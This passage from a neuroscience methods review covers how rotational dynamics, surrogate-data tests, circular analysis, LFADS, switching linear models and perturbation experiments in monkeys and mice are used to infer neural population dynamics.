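where θₙ is the neuron's preferred direction. Since cos(θ − θₙ) equals cos θ cos θₙ + sin θ sin θₙ, every reach is a mixture of just three patterns, however much the delays vary. Three basis-conditions would therefore reproduce the whole simulation, apart from noise, while varied delays increase the number of basis-neurons needed. The tuning models that Seely and colleagues tested came from the 2012 study, which had left out such variation. Reaches that differ in speed and curvature would need more patterns, so the real recordings are a harder case for delayed tuning than this simulation.

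Seely and colleagues write that a preference for basis-conditions is useful for rejecting models, but can't identify the source of the activity without a model to compare it with. This preference suggests that the recorded neurons contain most of the variables that determine what happens next, and those variables can include sensory feedback.

### Rotations from sensory feedback

Churchland and colleagues originally placed the dynamics in or around the motor cortex, but allowed that they might involve loops through the spinal cord and deeper parts of the brain. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) asked whether the dynamics required connections within the motor cortex at all. They trained artificial networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The networks received the arm's position,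 velocity and muscle activity with a 50-millisecond delay. In one task, the networks had to return the arm to its original position after a sudden push.

The researchers trained some of the networks without recurrent connections, so units within a layer could not influence each other. They also recorded from monkeys doing a similar task. The table shows how much of the change in each signal a pure rotation could predict.

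| Signal after a push to the arm | R² |
|---|---|
| Network with recurrent connections | 0.55 |
| Network without recurrent connections | 0.43 |
| Muscles of the simulated arm | 0.02 |
| Monkeys' motor cortex | 0.41 |
| Monkeys' somatosensory and parietal cortex | 0.49 |
| Monkeys' joint angles and velocities | 0.38 to 0.54 |
| Monkeys' muscles | 0.02 to 0.09 |

Sensory feedback from the arm can produce rotations because the position and velocity of a limb swinging out and back peak at different times, as they do in a pendulum. Activity in a network that only relayed these signals would appear to rotate. Activity in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body, also rotated when monkeys made ordinary reaches, so rotations are not unique to the motor cortex, the area that was supposed to generate movement.

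The rotations also depended on the task. When the simulated arm had to follow a target moving at constant speed, without swinging out and back, a pure rotation predicted only 13 percent of the change in the recurrent network's activity.

These results don't show that feedback caused the rotations reported in 2012. Churchland and colleagues had pointed out that the hand does not move during roughly the first 150 milliseconds of the neural rotation, so feedback from the movement can't explain most of their 200-millisecond window. Signals from other parts of the brain, including copies of the commands sent to the muscles, could still explain it. Also, in the networks with recurrent connections, the fit with no restriction on M was much better than for surrogate data with the same covariances, but in the networks without them it was no better. Kalidindi and colleagues conclude that rotations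 can arise in the motor cortex, in the wider motor system or in both.

Experiments that interrupt the inputs can help separate these possibilities. Vyas and colleagues cite work by Sauerbrei and colleagues, who found that the cortex needs continuous input from the thalamus to generate its activity during skilled movements. At least for those movements, then, motor cortex doesn't run entirely by itself once preparation has set its starting state, but the finding doesn't show how much of the pattern the input supplies. Brain-computer interfaces, like the one in the cursor experiment by Sadtler and colleagues, allow another test because they can show which patterns an animal can't change.

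## Testing methods on data whose structure is known

In the dispute over jPCA, nobody knew whether the motor cortex generates its own rotations, so the recordings couldn't show how often the method is wrong. To find that out, researchers need data whose structure they know. They can run the method on surrogate data that lack the structure in question and see how much of that structure still appears in the results. Or they can run the method on a machine that engineers fully understand and compare the results with the design.

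### What shuffling destroys

The most common surrogate is a shuffled copy of the recording. A pattern can easily pass this comparison, as phantom oscillations can, because shuffling also removes undisputed features, such as smoothness.

The choice of shuffle therefore matters. *Neural Population Dynamics Underlying Expected Value Computation* compares two shuffles of recordings made while animals judged the probability and size of rewards. A full shuffle destroyed all structure, and the resulting components pointed in every direction. A partial shuffle that kept the changes over time occasionally produced weak signals that looked like responses to probability or size.

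Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, used toy cases to show how misleading a full shuffle can be. In one, they looked for a readout, a weighted sum of the neurons that follows a chosen variable. The readout captured 99 percent of the variance, compared with 61 percent for shuffled data, so it looked significant. But about a third of the surrogate datasets that kept the simple features of the original did at least as well (P = 0.34).

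In the other, they fitted a law of motion to an oscillator and obtained a fit of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. Shuffled data gave only 0.09, which would put the oscillator's advantage at 0.78, but surrogate data with the same simple features gave 0.65, which reduces the advantage to 0.22. Smoothness probably explains much of the 0.65. PCA finds waves in smooth data, and one wave can predict how another will change because the rate of change of a sine is a cosine.

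### Surrogate data with the right covariances

Elsayed and Cunningham developed two ways to make better surrogates. Both treat a recording as a three-way table of times, neurons and conditions, and keep three sets of covariances:

- Across times: how similar the activity is at each pair of moments, which includes its smoothness.
- Across neurons: how strongly each pair of neurons varies together, which limits the number of dimensions.
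- Across conditions: how similar the responses are in each pair of conditions, which includes the neurons' tuning.

These covariances leave much of the data undetermined. A recording of 100 neurons at 100 moments in 10 conditions has 100,000 entries, while the three sets of covariances contain only 10,155 distinct numbers.

Corrected Fisher randomisation starts with an ordinary shuffle, then multiplies the shuffled data by a matrix of weights chosen to bring the three sets of covariances as close as possible to those of the recording. It needs less computation than the other method, but because it reuses the recorded responses, the surrogates may keep more of the original structure than the analyst intended.

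Tensor maximum entropy draws new data rather than reusing the responses. It samples from the most random probability distribution that has the required covariances on average. Randomness is measured by entropy, which is greatest when the data are as unpredictable as the constraints allow. When only the means and covariances are fixed, the distribution is Gaussian.

To construct it, the analyst first finds the principal components of each set of covariances, which gives patterns across times, across neurons and across conditions. The variance of the combination of time pattern i, neuron pattern j and condition pattern k is then

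1 / (aᵢ + bⱼ + cₖ)

where the analyst chooses the numbers a, b and c so that the total variance of every pattern matches the recording.

An example without conditions shows what this procedure discards. Suppose one pattern of neurons is active only early in a trial and another only late, each with a variance of 1.

| | Recording, early | Recording, late | Surrogate, early | Surrogate, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
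| Neuron pattern 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neuron pattern 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each neuron pattern and each period still has a total variance of 1, but the surrogates don't preserve the link between a particular pattern and a particular time.

A rotation needs this kind of link, because one neuron pattern must always lag another by a quarter of a cycle. The surrogates contain the same patterns and the same waves but pair them at random, so the state may turn one way in one condition and the opposite way in the next. If the directions were independent, the state would turn the same way in two conditions half of the time, and in eight conditions one time in 128. But similar reaches produce similar activity, so real conditions are rarely independent. The surrogates preserve this similarity, which makes it much more likely that the directions match by chance.

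A fixed order of firing also links particular neurons to particular times, so a result that exceeds these surrogates doesn't rule out Lebedev and colleagues' explanation for rotations.

### Results from prefrontal and motor cortex

Elsayed and Cunningham applied their framework to findings from two brain areas. In the prefrontal cortex, they tested readouts of the stimulus and the decision, similar to those from demixed PCA. The stimulus readouts were no better than expected from the neurons' tuning and the other simple features, but the decision readouts were better than expected.

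Finding a stimulus readout therefore adds little to what was already known about those neurons, even if the brain uses that readout. The decision readouts add something new, but they may reflect movement rather than the decision itself, as may the decision components of demixed PCA.

The simple features did not fully explain the dynamics in the motor cortex. But the surrogate data still showed some rotation, so part of the rotational pattern is expected from the covariances.

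Kalidindi and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared their recurrent artificial network with surrogates generated by tensor maximum entropy. A pure rotation predicted 55 percent of the change in the output layer's activity, compared with a median of 27 percent for the surrogates. With an unrestricted linear law, the figures were 83 and 49 percent. A researcher who saw only the surrogates' 49 percent might well have taken it as good evidence of dynamics.

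### Limits of the surrogate test

Kalidindi and colleagues found the test unreliable with fewer than 30 signals, so they couldn't use it on the six muscles of their simulated arm. Instead, they compared the muscles with equally small samples of the network's units. With few signals, the surrogates probably vary so much that even a real pattern falls within their range. With thousands of neurons, even a trivial departure from the surrogates may be statistically significant, so its size is more informative than the P value.

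A stronger result on the recording than on the surrogates also doesn't show which additional structure is responsible. Surrogates generated by tensor maximum entropy are Gaussian and can include negative firing rates, whereas real neurons often fire in bursts and their rates are never negative. A method sensitive to the shape of a distribution, such as ICA, could distinguish the recording from the surrogates by these differences alone.

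A more basic objection is that the population's dynamics may produce the "simple" features. If one group of neurons excites another, the two groups become correlated. Surrogates that keep this correlation also keep part of the connection's effect, and the test then treats that part as already explained. The objection is stronger for those who regard the population as the basic unit, because on that view a single neuron's tuning could result from what the population does. *Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019) describes neuroscience as moving towards this view.

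A negative result therefore doesn't rule out a dynamical circuit. A positive result is safer to interpret, because the surrogates already reproduce any structure that follows from the covariances alone. Analysts can also build surrogates that preserve only one or two of the three sets of covariances, to see which sets a pattern depends on.

### Simpler mechanisms as null models

Surrogate data don't specify a mechanism, but a researcher can propose a simpler mechanism and see how much of the recording it reproduces. Bondanelli, Deneux and colleagues did this in *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* (2021) for the burst of activity that follows the end of a sound. They analysed 2,343 neurons from three awake mice that heard 16 sounds. After each sound, the population's activity moved away from its baseline along a roughly circular path, and about five PCA components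 captured 80 percent of its variance. The responses to different sounds mostly occupied different dimensions, so all 16 together needed about 60 components.

In the simpler mechanism, neurons don't interact after the sound ends. Neuron i responds to sound s with

rᵢₛ(t) = aᵢₛLᵢ(t)

where Lᵢ(t) is a time course that belongs to the neuron, and aᵢₛ depends on its activity when the sound stops. The model reproduced the strength and the low dimensionality of the response to a single sound. This is a weak test, because with one sound and a free choice of Lᵢ(t), the equation can match almost anything. A curved path after one sound is therefore no evidence that the neurons interact.

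With several sounds, the model has to use one time course per neuron for all of them, and it could not capture how the responses differed between sounds. A model with connections between neurons did capture these differences. This is good evidence against fixed time courses, though a single-cell model whose time courses depended on the sound might do better.

Randomly connected networks are another useful null model. *Randomness with constraints* describes networks with balanced excitation and inhibition that, without any tuning of the model, produce the selectivity and correlations observed in mouse cortex. Selective neurons are therefore weak evidence that a circuit's wiring is specialised for a task.

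### Choosing and testing on the same data

An analysis can also create structure by using the same data twice. Suppose an experimenter records 1,000 neurons in two sessions while an animal hears two sounds, and no neuron prefers either sound. In each session, the measured difference between a neuron's responses to the two sounds is pure noise, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 spike.

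The experimenter averages the two sessions and keeps the 100 neurons with the largest difference in favour of the first sound. These neurons show an average preference of about 1.2 spikes in each session. The sessions agree only because the experimenter used both to select the neurons. If the experimenter had used only the first session, the selected neurons' average preference would have been about 1.8 spikes in that session and about zero in the second.

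Statisticians call this circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) demonstrated it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, using brain scans of people who judged either whether pictured objects were animate or whether they were pleasant. They used all the data to select voxels that responded differently in any two conditions, then trained a decoder on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. Splitting the runs did not make the test independent, because the even-numbered runs had already helped select the voxels. The decoder identified both the type of object and the task with more than 90 percent accuracy.

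The same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the type of object fell only to about 75 percent and remained significant. The circular analysis had exaggerated a real effect and created a false one, and nothing in the original results distinguished the two.

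Selecting voxels with strict statistics doesn't solve the problem. In another test, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, properly correcting for the number of voxels, and then used the same data to compare A with B. The difference was significant at the 5 percent level in 20 of 100 simulations. Voxels at the edge of the region were more likely to be selected if noise had raised their response to A.

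Kriegeskorte and colleagues also examined the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, or 42 percent, and another 20 gave too little information to judge. The distortion may have been small or affected only a minor result, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't conclude that the main claims of the 57 papers were wrong.

The same error can arise with single neurons. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who find no overall effect of a manipulation and then group the neurons by their activity before it. Neurons with low initial activity seem to fire more after the manipulation, partly because some were low only by chance and would have risen anyway.

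Decomposition is open to the same error because, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out, weighting is a continuous form of selection. A flat boundary can always separate 100 data points in 100 dimensions into any two groups, even if the points are pure noise. A component chosen to follow a variable will likewise follow it to some extent in the data used to choose the weights.

The usual remedy is to select on one part of the data and test on another. With cross-validation, the analyst has to repeat the selection for every split. Selecting voxels with one comparison and testing them with another that seems unrelated isn't always enough. Suppose the analyst selects voxels with a large combined response to A and B, then tests the difference between the two responses. If the experiment included fewer trials of B, the estimates for B are noisier, so the selected voxels' responses to B will tend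 to be overestimated.

Surrogate data are still necessary to rule out smoothness as the explanation, because both parts of the data are smooth. If the analyst chose the number of components or the plane to plot after looking at the results, they have to choose again in the same way for each surrogate data set. Otherwise the comparison favors the recording.

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) uses "circular" more broadly, for studies that present existing knowledge as a new discovery. Rubinov estimates that this problem affected more than three thousand network neuroscience studies over a decade, and proposes building existing knowledge into benchmark models and testing new claims against them. This extends Elsayed and Cunningham's approach beyond covariances.

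### A microprocessor with a known design

Surrogate data can reveal false discoveries, but they can't show whether a method finds the right explanation when there is one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the state of every transistor while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the data covered only the start of each one.

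Engineers understand this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to a circuit that adds them. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would produce this kind of description.

They decomposed the activity during *Space Invaders* with non-negative matrix factorisation, which minimises

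‖X − WH‖²

and allows no negative numbers in W or H. For the two-neuron table at the start of this report, this rule excludes the drive and the seesaw, because the seesaw has negative entries. It still doesn't give a unique answer. The two events fit the table exactly, but so do two components that each contain a single neuron.

Jonas and Kording extracted six components and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two components closely followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The processor needs these signals to work, but they reveal almost nothing about how it decodes an instruction or adds two numbers. The decomposition also missed the hierarchy of circuits altogether.

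Jonas and Kording chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they presented the clearest of the 150 possible matches. Selecting results this way favoured the method. It makes the matches less impressive, but it strengthens the negative result, because the hierarchy still didn't appear.

The data may explain part of the failure, because the chip was only starting its games and many of its functions may have been idle. The method was also linear, while transistors depend on one another in nonlinear ways, and it wasn't designed to find a hierarchy.

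### Lesions, tuning and rhythms in the chip

Perturbations didn't reveal the design either. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first image. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. Disabling any of the rest had no effect.

The transistors that the lesions linked to *Donkey Kong* belong to circuits with simple general functions, such as addition, and another game could depend on them too. The lesions correctly identified what each game needed, but a part can be necessary for a behaviour without being specialised for it. The same caution applies when researchers perturb a component of the brain.

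Other methods produced results that resembled findings in neuroscience but were similarly unhelpful. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although their function was not directly related to brightness. Average activity in different parts of the chip showed rhythms at different frequencies, but these rhythms were byproducts of the computation and revealed little about how information moved through the chip.

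Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps predict another. It correctly found that the chip's registers, which store numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. During *Pitfall*, however, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

### How much a chip can show about brains

The obvious objection is that brains differ from microprocessors. Neurons are noisy, come in many types and have far more inputs than transistors. Brains also have redundancy and can often adapt to damage, whereas losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game. Population methods may work better in a system that spreads each signal over many unreliable parts, as the strong reading assumes the brain does. A method could fail on the chip because the chip has no such population code.

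Jonas and Kording accept that the differences are a reason for caution, but reply that many of them should make the chip easier to understand than a brain. It has only one type of transistor, no noise and far fewer modules, and experimenters can record or disable any part of it. They also point out that brains, like chips, have modules that can change how they handle inputs and outputs, and that brain rhythms may act as clocks.

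Their reply doesn't fully answer the point about population codes, so the study is weak evidence about how often these methods fail in brains. Neuroscientists often treat a strong correlation between a component and a meaningful variable as a sign that they have learned how the circuit works, and the study is much better evidence against that inference. Components of the chip correlated strongly with real variables, but the correlations didn't explain how the chip worked. This is a counterexample to the inference no matter how much chips and brains differ.

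Jonas and Kording also tested what they call the "naïve use" of each method, without the follow-up experiments that a good laboratory would design. They expect lesions to be more informative if the experimenter can control which code the chip is running. If the chip only added numbers, for example, damage to the adder would be much easier to interpret. A researcher who suspected that the chip contained adders could also look for them directly. This is harder in the brain because nobody has a complete list of the operations to look for.

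## Fitting models of population dynamics and testing them by perturbation

A decomposition such as PCA describes where a population's activity is in state space at each moment. A dynamics model adds a rule for where the activity goes next. In general form,

x(t + 1) = F(x(t), u(t))

where x lists the strengths of a few components, u is input from outside the recorded population and F is the rule. jPCA fits a rule that allows only rotation. More flexible models can capture other kinds of motion, such as decay towards a resting point, and many of them work on single trials instead of averages.

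A dynamics model is easier to refute than a decomposition because its rule predicts how activity will continue from any starting point, including points that an experimenter reaches by stimulating neurons. But the prediction depends on the input u, and most of u is unknown because experimenters record only a small fraction of the neurons that influence a circuit.

### LFADS

A neuron that fires 20 spikes a second produces, on average, one spike in every ten 5-millisecond bins. The recording of a single trial is therefore mostly zeros, and averaging over trials hides the differences between them. *LFADS* (Latent Factor Analysis via Dynamical Systems; Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that estimates the firing rates on each trial by pooling information across neurons and times.

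At its centre is a recurrent neural network called the generator. Leaving out constant offsets, it works as follows:

g(t) = RNN(g(t − 1), u(t))

f(t) = Wg(t)

r(t) = exp(Vf(t))

Here g is the generator's internal state, f is a short list of factors (the strengths of the components) and r lists the neurons' firing rates. The exponential keeps the rates positive. LFADS treats the recorded spikes as random events that occur at these rates.

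The generator follows the same rule on every trial, so trials differ only in their starting state g(0) and their input u(t). A second network, the encoder, reads the whole trial forwards and backwards to estimate g(0). A third network, the controller, compares the encoded spikes with the latest factors to estimate u(t).

Training maximises

log-probability of the spikes − penalty on g(0) − penalties on u(1), u(2), …

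Each penalty measures how far an estimate departs from a default distribution, or prior, with a mean of zero. If an estimated input has mean m and the same standard deviation σ as the prior, its penalty is m²/(2σ²). The model therefore uses large inputs only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh their penalty.

The user decides how many factors to allow, whether to include inferred inputs, how many dimensions those inputs have and what the priors look like. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark of models for recordings from several brain regions, tunes further settings separately for each session and task. These include the penalty weights and the rate of "coordinated dropout", which corrupts random entries in the data and scores the model only on how well it reconstructs them. Without this step, the network could copy each spike from input to output. The benchmark also uses a prior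 that favours smoothly changing inputs, which amounts to an assumption about unrecorded brain regions.

Sussillo and colleagues tested LFADS on synthetic data with known rates and dynamics, and it recovered both better than existing methods did. They justify the inferred inputs by arguing that if a powerful dynamical system can't generate the data, something outside it must have intervened. If a flexible, well-trained generator fails without input, that is evidence of an input. But success doesn't rule one out, because a recurrent network can learn to imitate the effects of an input that arrives in much the same form on every trial.

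LFADS also generates its estimated rates from a dynamical system by design, so smooth, lawful trajectories in its output are weak evidence that the recorded circuit generates its own activity.

### Switching linear models

The rule that LFADS learns is spread over the many weights of a network and is hard to read. A switching linear model is easier to inspect because it divides the dynamics into a few regimes, each with its own linear rule:

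x(t + 1) = Aₖx(t) + Bₖv(t) + bₖ + noise

y(t) = Cx(t) + d + noise

The index k is the current regime, v is any input the experimenter measured, and y is the recorded activity. In the recurrent version (rSLDS), the chance of switching regimes depends on x, so each regime tends to cover its own part of the state space.

Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, fitted this model to recordings from mice during social encounters. They used the fewest dimensions and regimes that captured 90 percent of the variance in cross-validation, which came to seven or eight dimensions and three or four regimes. For v, they used the distance between the animals and the angle at which the animals faced each other, because the recorded neurons respond to the smell of other males, which is hard to measure.

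The matrix A shows how fast activity fades in each direction. An eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1 corresponds to a time constant of

τ = −Δ / ln λ

where Δ is the length of a time-step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, an eigenvalue of 0.99 gives a time constant of 10 seconds and an eigenvalue of 0.999 gives 100 seconds. A difference of less than 1 percent in the fitted number thus separates a circuit that loses its activity quickly from one that retains it for minutes. Time constants survive any re-mixing of the axes, but unmeasured input can change them completely.

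### One decay, four circuits

Suppose a single number x describes a population's activity, which starts at 1 and falls by 10 percent at every step. The obvious rule is x(t + 1) = 0.9x(t), with no input. But the population may also receive input from another region whose own activity is fading. The rule

x(t + 1) = ax(t) + (0.9 − a) × 0.9ᵗ

produces exactly the same decay for any value of a. The second term is the unmeasured input, and a is the share of its activity that the population retains by itself.

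| a | Unmeasured input | Activity over time | Input penalty | Effect of a pulse of 1, five steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | 1, 0.9, 0.81, … | 0 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.9ᵗ | 1, 0.9, 0.81, … | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.9 × 0.9ᵗ | 1, 0.9, 0.81, … | 2.13 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.1 × 0.9ᵗ | 1, 0.9, 0.81, … | 0.03 | 1 |

With a = 0, the population only relays its input. With a = 1, it would hold its activity forever if the other region did not inhibit it. All four circuits fit the recording perfectly and would fit held-out trials equally well.

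The input penalty in the table is half the sum of the squared inputs over a long trial, as in LFADS with σ = 1 and an input weight fixed at 1. It is lowest for a = 0.9, so a model trained this way would return the circuit without input, even if the real population only relayed signals from elsewhere. A switching linear model with no measured input would return the same circuit. The candidate circuits produce identical data, so in both cases the preference comes from the analyst's assumptions.

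Variation between trials can help detect unmeasured input. Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023), in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, analysed residuals, the differences between single trials and the average for their condition. Random disturbances that arise within the population fade at the rate set by a. With a = 0.5, a disturbance loses half its size in one step, while the average activity loses only a tenth. This difference would reveal the unmeasured input. But if the input fluctuates slowly from trial to trial, the residuals will also fade slowly, even with a = 0.

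A direct pulse of stimulation distinguishes the four circuits more clearly, as the last column shows, but only if the pulse leaves the input unchanged. If the population excites another region that excites it in return, the effect of the pulse will last as long as activity lasts in the whole loop.

### Patterns that monkeys struggle to produce

Experimenters can also test a supposed constraint by rewarding an animal for breaking it. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues did this in *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), which reports the cursor experiment that Humphries cites for the strong reading. A brain-computer interface converted the activity of 85 to 91 units into the cursor's velocity, and two monkeys had 7.5 seconds to move the cursor to one of eight targets.

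The interface worked in two steps. It first reduced the units' activity y to ten factors z, then converted the factors into a velocity v. Leaving out the influence of the previous velocity,

z = Ly

v = Kz

The ten factors described how the units normally varied together. After the monkeys had mastered this mapping, Sadtler and colleagues changed it in one of two ways:

- Within the usual subspace, v = KPz, where P shuffles the ten factors.
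- Outside the usual subspace, v = KLQy, where Q shuffles the units.

Suppose two neurons normally rise and fall together, and their joint rise moves the cursor right. A change within the subspace might make the same joint rise move the cursor left. A change outside the subspace might require one neuron to rise while the other falls.

One monkey had 600 trials to learn each new mapping and the other had 400. Sadtler and colleagues scored learning by how far the success rate and the time to reach the target recovered, with 1 for full recovery and 0 for none. The monkeys regained good control in the 42 sessions with changes within the subspace, but mostly stayed impaired in the 54 sessions with changes outside it. The difference was significant in both animals (P < 10⁻⁶ and P < 10⁻³). When the original mapping returned, performance dipped briefly after changes within the subspace but not after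 changes outside it. The dip is a sign that the monkeys had learned something they now had to undo.

To reduce the chance that the new mappings outside the subspace were harder for some other reason, Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of mapping for how much they impaired performance at first, how far they departed from the original mapping and how much individual units would have to change their tuning. They also excluded 14 sessions in which a monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials. Ten of these used mappings outside the subspace, so if the monkeys had given up because those mappings were too hard, the exclusions made the difference between the two kinds look smaller than it was.

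This is strong evidence that the subspace reflects a real limit on the motor cortex over a few hours. It doesn't show that the limit is permanent, and Sadtler and colleagues suggest that practice over several days could help. It also doesn't show that ten is the right number of dimensions. Estimates from different days ranged from 4 to 16, and the researchers think a somewhat different number would have given similar results.

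### One-way paths

Sadtler and colleagues tested which patterns a monkey could produce, but a dynamics model also predicts the order in which those patterns occur. Oby and colleagues tested this prediction in 2025. They used a cursor to show monkeys their own neural activity in real time, then prompted them to move the cursor along paths that ran backwards or sideways relative to the natural sequence (University of Pittsburgh, *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway*, 2025).

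The monkeys could not violate the sequence, even after extended practice. Pecchia adds in *The one-way paths of neural population activity* that they failed even though they could see how to do it and were offered a reward. Byron Yu, who co-led the work, calls the sequences "obligatory on a one-to-two-hour timescale".

The result counts against the idea that the sequences are a habit the animal can drop when the task changes. Smoothness alone can't explain it either, since a smooth path is equally smooth in reverse. Aaron Batista, who co-led the study, calls the findings "a direct causal test" of the idea that network dynamics constrain neural activity.

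The experiment does not show where the constraint comes from. If another region always sent its signals to the motor cortex in the same order, the motor cortex would follow that order, and a monkey would find that order just as hard to reverse. The fixed order of firing that critics proposed as an explanation for rotations in motor cortex would also produce one-way paths. Similarly, the monkeys in the earlier experiment may have struggled to leave the usual subspace because the inputs to the motor cortex can push its activity in only a few directions.

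### A line attractor in the hypothalamus

Nair and colleagues analysed recordings from neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus of male mice. Stimulating these neurons triggers attacks and silencing them prevents attacks, but very few of them fire specifically when a mouse attacks. Nair and colleagues suspected that the population might represent aggression in a way that single neurons did not reveal.

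In all six mice, the fitted model had one dimension with a much longer time constant than the others, over 100 seconds in the paper's example. This dimension accounted for about 20 percent of the variance. On a scale from 0 to 1, activity along it averaged 0.30 when the mouse sniffed an intruder, 0.66 when it mounted the intruder to assert dominance and 0.82 when it attacked.

Nair and colleagues interpret this as an approximate line attractor. In a perfect line attractor, activity stays wherever an input leaves it along a line, but returns to the line if something pushes it sideways. A simple version has the matrix

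```
A = [ 1    0  ]
    [ 0   0.5 ]
```

which preserves activity along the first axis and halves activity along the second at every step. The hypothalamus would be a leaky version, with a value slightly below 1 in place of the 1. Such a circuit could store how aggressive the mouse is and keep that level between attacks.

To measure this structure, they calculated a score

log₂(τ₁/τ₂)

from the two longest time constants. All six mice scored above zero, but this is a weak test because τ₁ is by definition the longer of the two, so the score can't be negative. The comparison with the medial preoptic area, another part of the hypothalamus, is more informative. The same analysis gave scores close to zero there, so the method doesn't find a dominant slow dimension in every recording.

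The main alternative to an attractor is an unmeasured input. Activity stayed high after the experimenters removed an intruder and then decayed over tens of seconds, as expected from an attractor. But the intruder's smell may also have lingered and faded, which could produce the same decay. Models without the distance and angle as inputs gave similar time constants, so those two inputs weren't responsible for them, but an unmeasured signal could be.

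More aggressive mice also had longer time constants (r² = 0.77 across 14 animals). This fits the idea that the circuit sustains aggression, but it would also be expected if longer fights gave the circuit longer input. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive test requires perturbing the neurons.

### Stimulating selected neurons

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) carried out that test in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. Their microscope could stimulate individual neurons with light only if the mouse's head was fixed, which prevented it from fighting. They therefore used mice that watched other mice fight. In freely moving animals, about 70 percent of the neurons that contributed to the slow dimension were the same for fighting and watching.

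They fitted the switching model to each mouse's activity while it watched the other mice. They then removed the other mice and stimulated five of the neurons with the largest weights in the slow dimension. Each pulse lasted two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses. The table shows the results.

| Neurons stimulated | Response of the population |
|---|---|
| Five from the slow dimension (8 mice) | activity rose further with each pulse and did not return to baseline in between |
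| Five from a faster dimension (7 mice) | activity rose during each pulse, then returned to baseline |
| Slow neurons first, then fast ones | activity left the line, then returned to its new position on it |
| Randomly chosen neurons outside both dimensions | no activity along either dimension |

In the one-dimensional example, this corresponds to a value of *a* close to 1. If the population had only relayed a slow signal from elsewhere, the effect of the pulses would have faded quickly, because the other mice had gone and the light reached only the chosen neurons. The accumulation also appeared in slow-dimension neurons that the experimenters had not stimulated, even when they excluded cells within 50 micrometres of a target.

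Vinograd and colleagues then stimulated single neurons to see which others responded. About 36 percent of the tested pairs within the slow group had a stronger connection than any pair linking a slow neuron to a fast one. These connections may be indirect, passing through other cells. Across eight mice, those with stronger connections showed slower decay while watching a fight (r² = 0.59 after the first pulse and 0.87 after the third). The sample is small, but connection strength and decay were measured in different parts of the experiment, which makes this better evidence than the earlier correlation with aggressiveness.

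The stimulation results are much harder to explain by unmeasured input than the original recordings were. Several questions remain:

- **Location.** The stimulated neurons may have excited another region that sent activity back. The persistence would then belong to a loop, of which the recorded neurons were only a part.
- **Mechanism.** In simulations, networks with fast synapses could not retain activity for long enough at the measured density of connections, while networks with signals lasting about 20 seconds could. This points to slow chemical signalling, but Vinograd and colleagues inferred it from the model.
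- **The rise in activity.** The rate at which activity climbed when a fight began had no relation to the strength of the connections (r² = 0.01), so outside input may drive that part.
- **Behaviour.** The stimulation caused no obvious change in what the restrained mice did. It therefore doesn't show that moving activity along the line makes a mouse more aggressive.

The line is also short, since activity stopped accumulating after the third pulse. A circuit that stores a few levels of activity for about a minute would fit these data about as well as one that stores a continuous value.

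*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* extends the approach to freely moving female mice. Briefly silencing the region pushed activity off the line, and activity then returned to the nearest stable point. A model fitted without data from the silencing or the 20 seconds after it predicted the path of the return, which is a stricter test than fitting the model to that path.

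Recovery after silencing is weaker evidence of lasting storage than the accumulation of brief pulses. Suppose a population retains half its activity at each step and receives a constant input of 0.5, so its activity settles at 1. If an experimenter silences it, its activity climbs back towards 1 through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, even though the population stores nothing for long. An outside input can therefore restore activity to its old level, but it can't explain why brief pulses add up.

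### When silencing gives two answers

Silencing a region shows whether a behaviour depends on it, but the answer can change with how long the region is silenced. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on zebra finches by Otchy and colleagues (2015). Temporarily silencing one song region disrupted singing at once. After permanent lesions of the region, the birds sang badly for a while and then recovered.

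Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits. For example, a downstream region might work only when its total input reaches 10 units. It receives 6 units from neurons that carry the song and 4 units of steady background from the silenced region. Without the background, the downstream region stops working, even though the missing input carried no information about the song. If its threshold later falls to 6, the song returns.

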